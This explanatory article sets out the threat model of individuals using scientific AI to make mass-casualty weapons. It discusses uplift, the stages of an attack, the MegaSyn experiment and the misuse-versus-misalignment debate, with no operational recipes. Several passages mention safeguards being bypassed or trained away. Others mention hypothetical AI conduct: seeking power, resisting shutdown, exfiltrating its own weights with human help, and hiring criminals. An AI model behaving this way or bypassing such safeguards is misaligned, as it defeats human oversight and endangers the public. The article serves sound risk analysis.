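# Misuse of scientific AI by individuals to make weapons of mass destruction

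## What the threat model claims

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what means and past which defences. In the threat model of individual misuse, one person or a handful of people want to kill a great many others and turn to an AI with expert scientific knowledge for help in making the weapon. The weapon could be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN), or any other weapon able to kill or injure very many people in a single attack. Until now, making such weapons has mostly required a state, or at least an organisation with money and trained staff. Proponents of this threat model claim that an AI able to teach, plan and troubleshoot like a specialist will remove much of that requirement, and that sooner or later someone who wants to cause mass death but lacks the training will use it to do so. The AI need not have feelings or aims of its own, because the intent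 comes from the person.

A quarter of a century ago, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", because these technologies would require neither large facilities nor rare raw materials. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, quotes Joy and updates his argument. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has inside knowledge of its tests and a commercial interest in how people see its safety work. He argues that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and that few people have both. He fears that AI could provide something like technical support, interactively guiding a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months and helping when a step goes wrong.

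### The four parts of the claim

In the threat model, a catastrophe happens only if four conditions are all met. Someone must want mass death enough to work for it. An AI must supply expertise that this person lacks. The person must be able to get the materials and equipment. Finally, the defences must fail, including the AI company's filters, suppliers' checks on their customers, the police and, after an attack, hospitals and vaccines.

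Only the part about expertise concerns the AI. A model's correct answers to virology questions are evidence about that part, but not about the other three. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) argue in *The PPOu Framework* that the likelihood of malicious use depends on the skills, resources and intentions of the people involved as well as on the model. They ask separately whether a system can do the harmful task at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. A tester who gets one dangerous answer from a chatbot has answered the first question but not the third. Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that most people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for months of careful work, although he would not want to rely on that.

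### Terms

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI to bring about. A pupil who gets a chatbot to forge a sick note is misusing it, but a chatbot that gives the pupil the wrong exam date has made a mistake. Knowledge or tools are dual-use when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as skill with locks serves both locksmiths and burglars. Such overlap is common in biology. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that information for making a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". A provider therefore cannot remove the danger by removing biology from its AI without also losing the medical benefits.

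Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI than with other resources such as the internet. If twenty novice bakers make sourdough with a search engine and another twenty have a chatbot as well, the uplift is the difference in how many loaves rise. Measuring it therefore requires a comparison group without the AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by Amazon researchers and CBRN specialists, also distinguishes between help with writing a plan from scratch and help with improving a plan the person already has. Some writers use the word more loosely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines uplift as the ability of AI systems to do complex research faster and with less need for human expertise, which describes what the AI can do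 rather than how much it helps a particular person.

A novice is a person with little or no laboratory training, though studies define the term differently. For the biological part of their work, Gupta and colleagues wanted people with at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but no completed degree in the field. In January 2026, Amodei was concerned about someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology. The difference probably matters, as Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

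Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. Sceptics argued in 2023 that models added little because everything dangerous was already on Google; Amodei replies that search engines never supplied the practical know-how. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates the marginal risk of a downloadable model as minimal where it only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations never make this comparison systematically. Even when evaluators do make it, they can miss risk that builds up over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) warns that successive model releases can each add very little risk but together add a good deal.

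Safeguards are measures that stop a model or its provider from giving dangerous help. A school's homework assistant might be trained to decline to write a pupil's essay, and a separate filter might block the essay if the model writes one anyway. Large providers use both kinds of safeguard against questions about weapons. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and modify. A clinic can adapt one to a language that the big companies neglect and use it for medical notes on its own computers, so that no patient data leaves the building. A malicious user can also modify the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

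### Language models and biological design tools

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are general language models, which learn mainly from text and can be asked about anything. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs them. Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* and argued that the two kinds of model carry different risks. Sandbrink argued that language models mostly bring existing knowledge to people who did not have it, while design tools could let people who are already skilled make something worse than anything that exists now. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time.

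A novice is much more likely to get help from a language model than from a design tool, because interpreting a design tool's output takes expertise. This difference is shrinking as developers build chat interfaces into design software and general models become able to operate the specialised tools for a user, though Bengio and colleagues find little research on how much easier this makes things for a beginner. The tools themselves are often openly available. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. That is about eight of thirteen tools, since Bengio and colleagues put the potentially dangerous group at 23% of the leading tools.

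As of December 2026, public AI systems can search and combine scientific literature, write analysis code, plan experiments and answer questions about laboratory problems better than most specialists can. They also work as agents, carrying out many steps and operating other software with little supervision. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that wrote scripts directing a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly, and report that Claude autonomously designed new proteins that passed experimental tests. Scientists have used genome-scale design tools to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. Nobody has published a study in which an AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. Not every user has access to everything a model can do. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) note in *How AI makes biological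 research more dangerous* that Anthropic's most recent models have restrictions on biological queries that people could misuse.

### The stages of an attack

Any attack with a mass-casualty weapon requires four stages: planning (choosing what to do), acquisition (getting materials and equipment), production (making the weapon and putting it into usable form) and delivery (bringing it to its victims). Gupta and colleagues divide these stages more finely and vary them by weapon. Their nuclear sequence has no production stage because the scenario they gave participants involved obtaining and moving something rather than building it.

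An AI that helps a great deal with one stage may make no difference if the person still cannot complete another. Planning is mostly reading and writing, where language models are strongest. Production is physical work, and much of it depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually learn by doing. Chan and colleagues conclude that the uplift so far is mainly in digital tasks and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier. They want evaluators to separately measure information gathering, experiment planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure, because a high score on one does not imply a high score on another.

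### What "cheap" means

Writers who warn of "cheap" weapons of mass destruction usually mean weapons within reach of a person or small group, not only of a state. That depends on money, but also on time, premises, skill and the number of people who have to keep the secret. A project can be "cheap" in this sense and still be slow, difficult and likely to fail.

Expertise used to be one of the largest barriers to making these weapons, since someone who lacked it had to train for years or recruit people who might refuse or talk. AI could lower that barrier, but the others stay roughly the same, so Chan and colleagues expect the effect to differ by actor. A lone individual gains information and troubleshooting but still has to do the physical work, while an organised group can pool skills and facilities and do more with the same information. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the career-advice organisation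 80,000 Hours thinks terrorists are less likely than states to obtain systems that could invent new weapons, because large companies and governments will probably control them. It allows for exceptions through stolen models, open-weight models and tricks that get past safeguards. This doubt applies less to the more modest worry that an ordinary public model could help someone make a weapon that experts already understand.

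### Why most writers put biology first

Because an AI supplies knowledge, it should matter most for weapons where the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, and least where the main obstacle is obtaining a substance that nobody will sell.

| Weapon | What most limits an individual | How far the harm reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Expertise, above all in physical laboratory work | A contagious agent can spread by itself |
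| Chemical | Quantity, as well as skill and controlled ingredients | Mostly the people exposed at the time |
| Radiological | Access to strong radioactive sources | The contaminated area |
| Nuclear | Fissile material | A city or more |
| Explosives | Quantity | The blast |
| Drones | What they can carry | Depends on the load |
| Cyberattacks | Skill, and the defences of the target | Very wide, but seldom deadly |

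The ranking also depends on how many victims count as "mass". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites laws in California and New York that define a catastrophic risk as one contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum of 100 casualties, while Amodei writes of millions. Chemical weapons and even ordinary explosives qualify if the threshold is 50 or 100 victims. With a threshold of a million, the only realistic candidates are contagious disease and nuclear weapons, and an individual cannot get the material for a nuclear weapon.

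Nuclear weapons need fissile uranium or plutonium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. States produce this material in large plants and guard it, and advice from a chatbot cannot replace it. Chemical weapons are limited by quantity. A poison does not multiply, so an attacker who wants ten times the victims needs, very roughly, ten times as much of it, with more purchases and more chances for someone to notice. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had skilled members and an organisation behind them, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people by Amodei's count. A contagious agent does multiply, so the number of victims is not tied to the quantity used in this way. Amodei argues that it also puts defenders at a disadvantage, because the disease spreads unaided while detection, vaccination and treatment all take organisation across large populations. He adds that advances in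 molecular biology have already made the materials easier to get, which leaves expertise as the main obstacle.

Security specialists largely share the ranking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers a survey of 111 of them. Bettelheim and Owens report that the group's top concern was biology capable of starting a pandemic, not chemical attack, and that 70% think AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. A speaker in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* gives 70% for "already" and another 33% for the next few years. Those figures total 103%, so Bettelheim and Owens's version is probably right. The same speaker was surprised to find more agreement among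 the survey's respondents than among people who build biological models or have laboratory experience. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

Some of this emphasis may reflect where researchers have looked. Bengio and colleagues observe that evaluators have given less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. When Gupta and colleagues compared written attack plans across all four CBRN classes, they confirmed material uplift only in the radiological class. A written plan is far from a working weapon, and the result comes from one company's pre-release test, but it is a reason not to treat the non-biological classes as settled.

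Explosives, drones and cyberattacks are marginal to the threat model. Individuals have long been able to make explosives, so AI has less of a barrier to remove, and the harm does not spread after the blast. Drones are vehicles, so they belong to the delivery stage. Cyberattacks are the only type on the list in which AI already does much of the work at scale, but Amodei ranks them below biology because they are much less likely to kill and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. 80,000 Hours considers the gravest danger from cyberattacks to be indirect, such as the theft of information needed for a biological weapon. It also warns that no such list should be treated as complete, since physicists first conceived of nuclear weapons only twelve years before Hiroshima.

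## Why the AI need not be conscious, autonomous or misaligned

Many warnings about advanced AI concern systems that resist their makers or pursue goals that nobody gave them. The threat model of individual misuse assumes none of this. Its core is a short argument:

1. An AI can have expert scientific ability without having feelings, acting on its own or having aims of its own.
2. An AI of this kind can give useful help to someone who intends mass murder.
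3. Some people intend mass murder.
4. For at least one of them, expert help would be decisive, because they could manage everything else: the materials, the physical work and the defences.

It follows that an AI with no feelings, autonomy or aims of its own could make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. The argument is valid, but it shows only that this could happen, not how large the risk is.

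Hardly anyone disputes that some people want to kill indiscriminately, though it is less clear how many of them would work at it for months. The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that they lack only expertise, since much of the work is physical. The premises about the AI itself are much harder to deny.

### Four properties that people run together

Intelligence, feelings, the ability to act and aims of one's own would each contribute something very different to an attack. Because humans have all four, people may naturally assume that a machine with one of them has the others. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth's warning against linking consciousness too quickly with intelligence or language merely because they go together in humans.

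| Property | Meaning | What it would add to the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The ability to solve problems | The expertise that the attacker lacks |
| Sentience | The capacity for felt experience | Nothing directly |
| Agency | The ability to plan and act towards a goal, whoever chose it | Work that the attacker would otherwise have to do |
| Aims of its own | Goals that neither developers nor users gave it | A second party with intentions, which might help or hinder |

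A car's route planner finds the best way across a city but does not drive the car, so it has a little intelligence and no agency. A driverless taxi has agency, since it acts to reach a destination, but the passenger chose the destination. The taxi would have an aim of its own if it started avoiding the depot so that nobody could take it out of service. Sentience does not imply scientific ability either, since a mouse is probably sentient but cannot help with chemistry.

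*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) argues that engineers should build AI that no theory of consciousness could classify as conscious. Hoel expects this to make AI much safer, because an AI with good grounds for believing that it felt nothing would have no selfish reason to resist shutdown, and nobody could argue that its welfare outweighed that of humans. Yet Hoel concedes that people might still use such an AI "in incredibly dangerous ways". This concession gives some support to setting sentience aside, since it comes from a paper that argues for the safety of unconscious machines.

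The threat of misuse does not depend on whether the AI is conscious. If it did, nobody could now say whether the threat existed. Hoel counts hundreds of theories of consciousness, with no agreement among scientists on which is right, and reports that one method of combining them gives probabilities of consciousness from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions.

An AI can refuse to help because of its training, whether or not it feels anything. Feelings would not guarantee that it pitied the victims and refused, since human murderers have feelings too. Sentience could still matter indirectly, because developers who came to believe that their models suffered might hesitate to run some of the harsher safety tests. Hoel thinks these tests are easier to justify on a system that feels nothing.

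Agency is a harder case because it comes in degrees and can make misuse easier. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability "to change the world to achieve goals". An AI that only gives advice can still be misused, because the person supplies the agency by reading the answer, buying what is needed and doing the work. An AI that can operate other software takes over some of this, which may help a person who could not have done it alone.

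### A drug-discovery program with its scoring reversed

An experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, shows that an AI need contribute little beyond problem-solving. In 2020, a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery software. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to try misusing their own program, MegaSyn. They and their colleagues published the result in 2022.

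MegaSyn proposes new molecules, scores them, and uses the scores to find better candidates. Normally it rewards predicted activity against a disease and penalises predicted toxicity. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which it predicted to be more toxic than one of the deadliest nerve agents.

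No one thinks MegaSyn had feelings or a plan. It ran when someone started it and stopped when it had finished. The researchers chose its scoring rule for both the medical use and the harmful one, and the only difference between the two uses was what the researchers wanted. Urbina said the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before". A program that can predict toxicity well enough to avoid it can use the same predictions to search for it.

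The experiment did not show that MegaSyn could give anyone a weapon. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the 40,000 molecules as "highly toxic", but that was the program's prediction, and the announcement also confirms that the team made no physical molecules. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about going even this far, so they neither narrowed down the list nor tested anything on it. Nobody therefore knows how many of the new candidates could be made, or how many would be as poisonous as predicted. The list included known weapons, which suggests that the predictions had some value, but this is not enough to judge how reliable the rest were.

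Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought it premature to regulate such software before anyone had shown that it could readily help develop a weapon. Elana Fertig, a specialist in quantitative science at Johns Hopkins, suggested that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

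Both may be right, but neither point has much to do with an untrained individual. Specialists ran the experiment, using a tool they had built themselves. Deadly chemicals were also known long before AI, and a longer list of them doesn't help an attacker obtain the quantity needed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI can have dangerous scientific ability without sentience, agency or aims, but it does little to show that a lone attacker could complete a weapon.

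### Bengio on danger without consciousness

Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has made a similar argument about AI in general. One objection he answered in his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* was that no one in their right mind would ask a computer to destroy humanity. He replied that history is full of people doing terrible things, and that a few people with violent or misguided intentions are enough if they get access to very dangerous technology. He gave the example of Chaos-GPT, an AI program that someone had instructed, as a joke, to destroy humanity. Bengio thought that AI was not yet competent enough to cause such harm, but he asked whether that would still be true in five or ten years.

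He argued that the danger of a technology depends on its power, its autonomy and how many people can use it. Nuclear weapons are powerful, but very few people can get near one. Anyone can download AI software or use it over the internet, generally without a licence, and chatbots accept instructions in ordinary language, so users don't need to know how to program. AI also doesn't need a mind to be deadly. He pointed out that even a virus could destroy humanity.

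The FAQ also contains a simple calculation that separates misuse from misalignment. Bengio asked readers to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that regulation does not change:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build an AI that outperforms humans at a vast array of tasks, at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone deliberately instructs such an AI to do something catastrophic.
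- C: given A, someone's instructions make such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D).

The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. If engineers solve misalignment completely, C is zero and the formula becomes A × B × (1 − D), which is still above zero as long as someone might give the instruction and the defences might fail. With invented values of 50% for A, 20% for B and 90% for D, the risk is 1%. Raising C from zero to 20% increases the risk to 1.8%. Misalignment therefore adds to the risk from misuse but is not a condition for it.

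In the FAQ, Bengio argued from intentions and agency and did not mention consciousness. About a year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote that consciousness is poorly understood and "will not necessarily matter" for the risk of extinction. He argued that what matters is what an AI can do and what it intends. He was discussing AIs with goals of their own, but the argument also applies to misuse, where the intention is the user's.

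The AI in both texts still has agency, however, because someone who instructs an AI to achieve a catastrophe is using an AI that pursues goals, even if the goals are somebody else's. The argument that AI can be dangerous without agency depends on AIs that only answer questions or propose designs. Bengio's own plan for safer AI is a good way to examine that argument.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building "Scientist AI", a powerful AI with no agency. They believe that the worst scenarios for losing control of AI all involve systems that pursue goals, and that most of AI's benefits do not require such systems. Scientist AI would have a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track their own uncertainty. If someone asked whether a treatment works, the system would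 estimate the probability that it does, given the evidence.

Today's language models are trained to imitate human writing and then to produce answers that human raters like. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio compared this to training an actor and said he would like to train a psychologist instead. If a job applicant tells an interviewer "I agree with you", an actor learns to repeat the line, while a psychologist notes that the applicant said it and considers why, including that the applicant may just want the job.

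Several design choices are meant to prevent the system from developing agency. The training objective would not depend on the system's effects on the real world. Its designers could also have it predict events in an imagined world where it did not exist, so that it could not gain anything by influencing events through its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues foresee it helping human scientists, assisting research into more advanced AI, and acting as a guardrail for other AIs. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high.

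The plan is meant to prevent loss of control, and it leaves much of the misuse problem unsolved. A system that explains nature truthfully, designs experiments and has no goals of its own is very close to the AI in the misuse threat model. Bengio acknowledged in the talk that very intelligent machines "in the wrong hands" would still be dangerous even if humans never lost control of them. Removing agency would help somewhat, because the attacker would have to carry out every step. A guardrail could also withhold a harmful answer, but only if whoever runs the system leaves it switched on.

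Someone could turn a system without agency into an agent. In the FAQ, Bengio was confident that a safe and useful question-answering machine was possible, but he pointed out that it would not be hard to write a program that repeatedly asks the machine what to do next and then does it. Auto-GPT, an early experiment, had already done this with ChatGPT. He concluded that a method for building safe AI is not enough without political and social arrangements that make people follow it.

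### Two senses of "aligned"

Calling the AI in this threat model "not misaligned" can mislead, because an AI can be aligned with different groups. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use the term "alignment target" for the group whose goals an AI shares. If the target is the user, a better-aligned AI is more helpful to a user who wants to commit murder. If the target is everyone whose interests count morally, including the potential victims, an aligned AI should refuse to help.

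In the misuse threat model, the AI does what its user wants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that in misuse it "may function exactly as designed", which is true only in some cases. MegaSyn did what its developers wanted, and they were also its users. The large AI companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, so a user who gets such help from one has made it do what its developer tried to prevent. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it has in effect become its developer, and the retrained model may be perfectly aligned with the attacker.

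A chatbot that helps an attacker against its developer's wishes is not easy to classify. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. If the user has lied about the purpose, the AI does not know what it is contributing to, and the case is only misuse. If the AI recognises the purpose and helps anyway, the case seems to be both misuse and misalignment under this definition. Shah and colleagues would probably accept this, since they use "know" very broadly and do not treat the two categories as mutually exclusive.

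The AI need not be misaligned if alignment means obedience to the user. If alignment means respect for everyone affected, an AI that knowingly assists a mass murder is misaligned. But even an AI with impeccable values could help an attacker without realising it, just as a conscientious pharmacist may supply a poisoner who has a convincing story.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* also argues that technically aligned AI could lead to catastrophe because of how people choose to use it. Its scenarios include small groups acquiring cheap weapons, although it says war is perhaps the greater concern.

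### The alignment tradeoff

If obedience to users makes misuse easier, some work on alignment may make it easier too. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a future AI that pursues goals and is better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. An aligned AGI might let whoever controls it take power from humanity, just as a misaligned AGI might take power itself. The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued in 2023 that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment, because a fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want.

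Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment does not necessarily increase misuse, because an AGI aligned with everyone whose interests count would not help one person harm the rest. Whether alignment does increase misuse therefore depends on what the available techniques do in practice, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less optimistic about that.

They argue that an AI without any alignment training is unpredictable and hard to use, for good or ill. Developers commonly correct this with feedback training, in which people or another AI compare possible answers and the model is moved towards the preferred ones. The usual aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes the model follow instructions and give true answers, which is as useful to an attacker as to anyone else. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users keep finding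 ways around it, and a little further training can undo it. The developers of constitutional AI, one such feedback technique, acknowledged that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

An AI could share someone's goals as they are today (static alignment) or keep following them as they change (dynamic alignment). Dynamic alignment is more useful to someone with a long and complicated plan, because the AI keeps cooperating when the plan changes. It also protects better against an AI drifting away from human goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether current techniques produce static or dynamic alignment.

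Agency involves a similar trade-off. An AGI with little agency is less likely to seize power, but it also cannot decide to resist misuse. An AGI that firmly pursued the goal of not being misused would usually succeed, given its superhuman abilities. This is awkward for Scientist AI, whose safety comes from having no goals. But the argument applies only to AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that less capable agents remain vulnerable to misuse and can do more damage than a passive system, because they carry out the dangerous work themselves.

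The argument is plausible but does not establish how large the effect is, and the paper describes the matter as speculative. It considers only a few techniques, and many of its scenarios involve someone who wants to rule the world. A lone attacker looking for a tutor needs much less, only a model that understands questions and answers them correctly. The tradeoff probably applies to that person to a modest degree, since a model with no training in helpfulness makes a poor tutor. But companies usually train for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and the combined effect on misuse depends on how well the model's refusals withstand attempts to get around them.

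Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not want to give up on alignment, but they would like technical alignment papers to include a short assessment of how people could misuse the technique. They also favour measures that should reduce both misalignment and misuse, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making providers of computing power check who their customers are.

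### Ngo's objection

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) argued for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He said it makes sense only while AIs are tools. Once they are agents, he argued, a person will misuse one by telling it to go and do something, and what follows will look "identical in many ways except for the very first bit" to what would happen if the AI had the idea itself.

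Ngo finds the same overlap in the technical work. Developers have to monitor what users ask for and what AIs do, and they can use many of the same tools for both. Looking for an AI that behaves well until it sees a chance to rebel is similar to looking for one that someone has secretly trained to misbehave on a signal. Preventing one AI from corrupting another with a message is similar to preventing a human from doing so.

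Ngo argues that other distinctions matter more for policy, such as whether the threat comes from terrorists or states. States have built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss these weapons as a danger from terrorists with open models. A government worried about terrorists might want to restrict open models, while one worried about hostile states might want more of them, because open models help defenders and hostile states will have AI anyway. Ngo instead proposes the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, and thinks it will usually not matter who is in charge of such a group.

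Shah and colleagues separate risks by who has the bad intent, for the practical reason that the remedies differ. A developer can guard against a malicious user by restricting dangerous abilities to people it has vetted. It can guard against a malicious AI by improving human oversight during training and then treating the AI like an employee who may be a traitor. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise separates its two fields by whether someone intends the harm. Shah and colleagues' reason is only partly convincing, because they recommend monitoring and limits on access against both dangers, much as Ngo would predict.

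The alignment tradeoff is a better reason to treat misuse and misalignment as separate problems. If engineers build an AI that does exactly what its user wants, it is less likely to pursue some other aim but more likely to be used by a murderer. Ngo could reply that aligning the AI with everyone's interests would reduce both dangers. That is true, but a user could still get help from a well-meaning AI by lying about their purpose.

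The objection also applies less well to an individual attacker than to larger groups. Someone who wants only to kill is not trying to grab power, so the definition of a misaligned coalition does not quite fit, even though Ngo counts terrorist groups among the examples. As long as a person has to buy the supplies and do the laboratory work, that person's identity matters a great deal, because suppliers and the police can act on it. Ngo's argument will become stronger as AI agents take over more of those steps.

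### Where the two risks meet

Someone who steals a model's files gets much the same control over it as its developers have, and can retrain it for a different purpose. Good security therefore defends against people who would steal a model to misuse it, and also against an AI that tries to copy itself out of the company.

A person can also create a misaligned AI on purpose. In his 2025 talk, Bengio worried that people who would like humanity to disappear could give a sufficiently powerful model goals that conflict with everyone else's. This begins as misuse, but the person may lose control of the AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent with almost any goal may come to seek power and protect itself, because both help it reach that goal. An attacker who told a capable agent to kill people and then changed their mind might be unable to stop it.

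Finally, the AI might be the one to look for an accomplice. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own files. Bengio suggested in the FAQ that an AI could pay organised criminals for work without their knowing who the client was. In both cases the AI has the intent but relies on people to carry out the plan. A supplier's checks on its customers could still stop such a plan, because somebody has to place the order.

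## Estimating the risk from motive, ability and numbers of people

Knowing that an AI could enable an attack that would otherwise fail is not enough to tell whether to expect such an attack once in ten years or once in ten thousand. The frequency depends on how many people can use the AI, how many of them want to commit mass murder, and how much the AI helps them. Writers have worried about this combination for about 25 years, mostly without estimating the numbers.

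### From Joy to Amodei

Joy, who warned about extreme individuals in the magazine *Wired* in 2000, wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100, partly because he expected biotechnology to enable small groups and even single people to cause a catastrophe. Rees also bet publicly that an act of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties by the end of 2020. No attack caused close to that many. Whether an accident did depends on the origin of COVID-19, which is disputed.

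Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) made the idea more exact. Bostrom, a philosopher, considers it lucky that the material for a nuclear bomb is very hard to produce. He imagines a world of "easy nukes", in which a bomb could be made from a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass. Secrecy would have failed there because other physicists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have rid the world of glass and metal. Bostrom thinks extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

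Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they lost a great deal themselves. The world has a Type-1 vulnerability if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that these people make devastation extremely likely, given that states cannot watch everyone. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, far above the thresholds in recent laws. A more destructive technology can create this vulnerability even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities might well survive. If the same team could spend the year making a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably last only a few years.

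Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether such a technology lies ahead, but that it is unreasonable to be confident that none does. He argues that people vary so much that, for almost any action, somebody will choose it, however immoral or self-defeating. He says this almost follows from the law of large numbers, but it follows only if the motive is common enough relative to the number of people. If 100 million people have the means and one in a billion has the motive, the expected number of attackers is 0.1. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument about access in an interview, which *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* quotes before questioning how large such risks are. Ord said that as technology spreads, the pool of people that might contain someone with "omnicidal tendencies" grows thousands or millions of times larger.

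Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that people who could make a biological weapon today seldom want to kill at random. They have probably spent years in training and have careers to lose, and anyone who does want to kill at random is unlikely to have had the discipline for that training. If so, everyone has been protected because people with the skill tend to lack the motive, and an AI that supplies the skill without the years of study would remove that protection. Fortune (2026) noted that Amodei had warned about AI and biological weapons for years before the essay.

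### A model with four factors

The simplest way to put numbers on the argument is to multiply:

expected successes per year = people with access × share who would try in a given year × share of those who are able × chance of success

"Able" means able to do all the work. The chance of success accounts for what could still go wrong for an able person, such as arrest before the attack or an attack that hurts few people.

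As an invented example, suppose that 100 million people have access to a capable AI and that one in a million of them, or 100 people, would try to make such a weapon in a given year. If one in 10,000 of those is able to, and an able person succeeds 5% of the time, the expected number of successes is 100 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per year. If a better AI raised the share who are able to one in 100 and changed nothing else, the expected number would be 0.05 per year.

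When the expected number of successes per year is this small, it nearly equals the probability *p* of a success in that year, so the probability of at least one success in 20 years is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. This rises from about 1% in the first case to about 64% in the second, even though a hundred people try each year in both cases and almost all of them still fail in the second.

The third factor in the model has to be the share of would-be attackers who are able to carry out an attack, not the share of the whole population. If skilled people rarely want to kill, as Amodei claims, that share is lower among would-be attackers, and multiplying population averages overstates today's risk. An AI that teaches anyone who asks would raise ability most among the people who now lack it, including would-be attackers.

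Defences can reduce any of the factors, and halving any one of them halves the expected number of successful attacks. A company that restricts its model to vetted users reduces the number of people with access, and police surveillance reduces the chance of success. In a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković proposes deradicalisation to shrink the apocalyptic residual, which would lower the share of people who try.

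### Why one hard stage can hold everything back

An attacker has to complete all four stages of an attack, so ability is the product of the probabilities of completing each one. The next table uses invented numbers to split the figure of one in 10,000, also invented, among the stages and to show how it changes when an AI helps with some of them.

| | No AI | AI helps with planning | AI helps with planning and production |
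|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Acquisition | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Production | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Delivery | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Able to do all four | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 |
| At least one success in 20 years | 1% | 2% | 64% |

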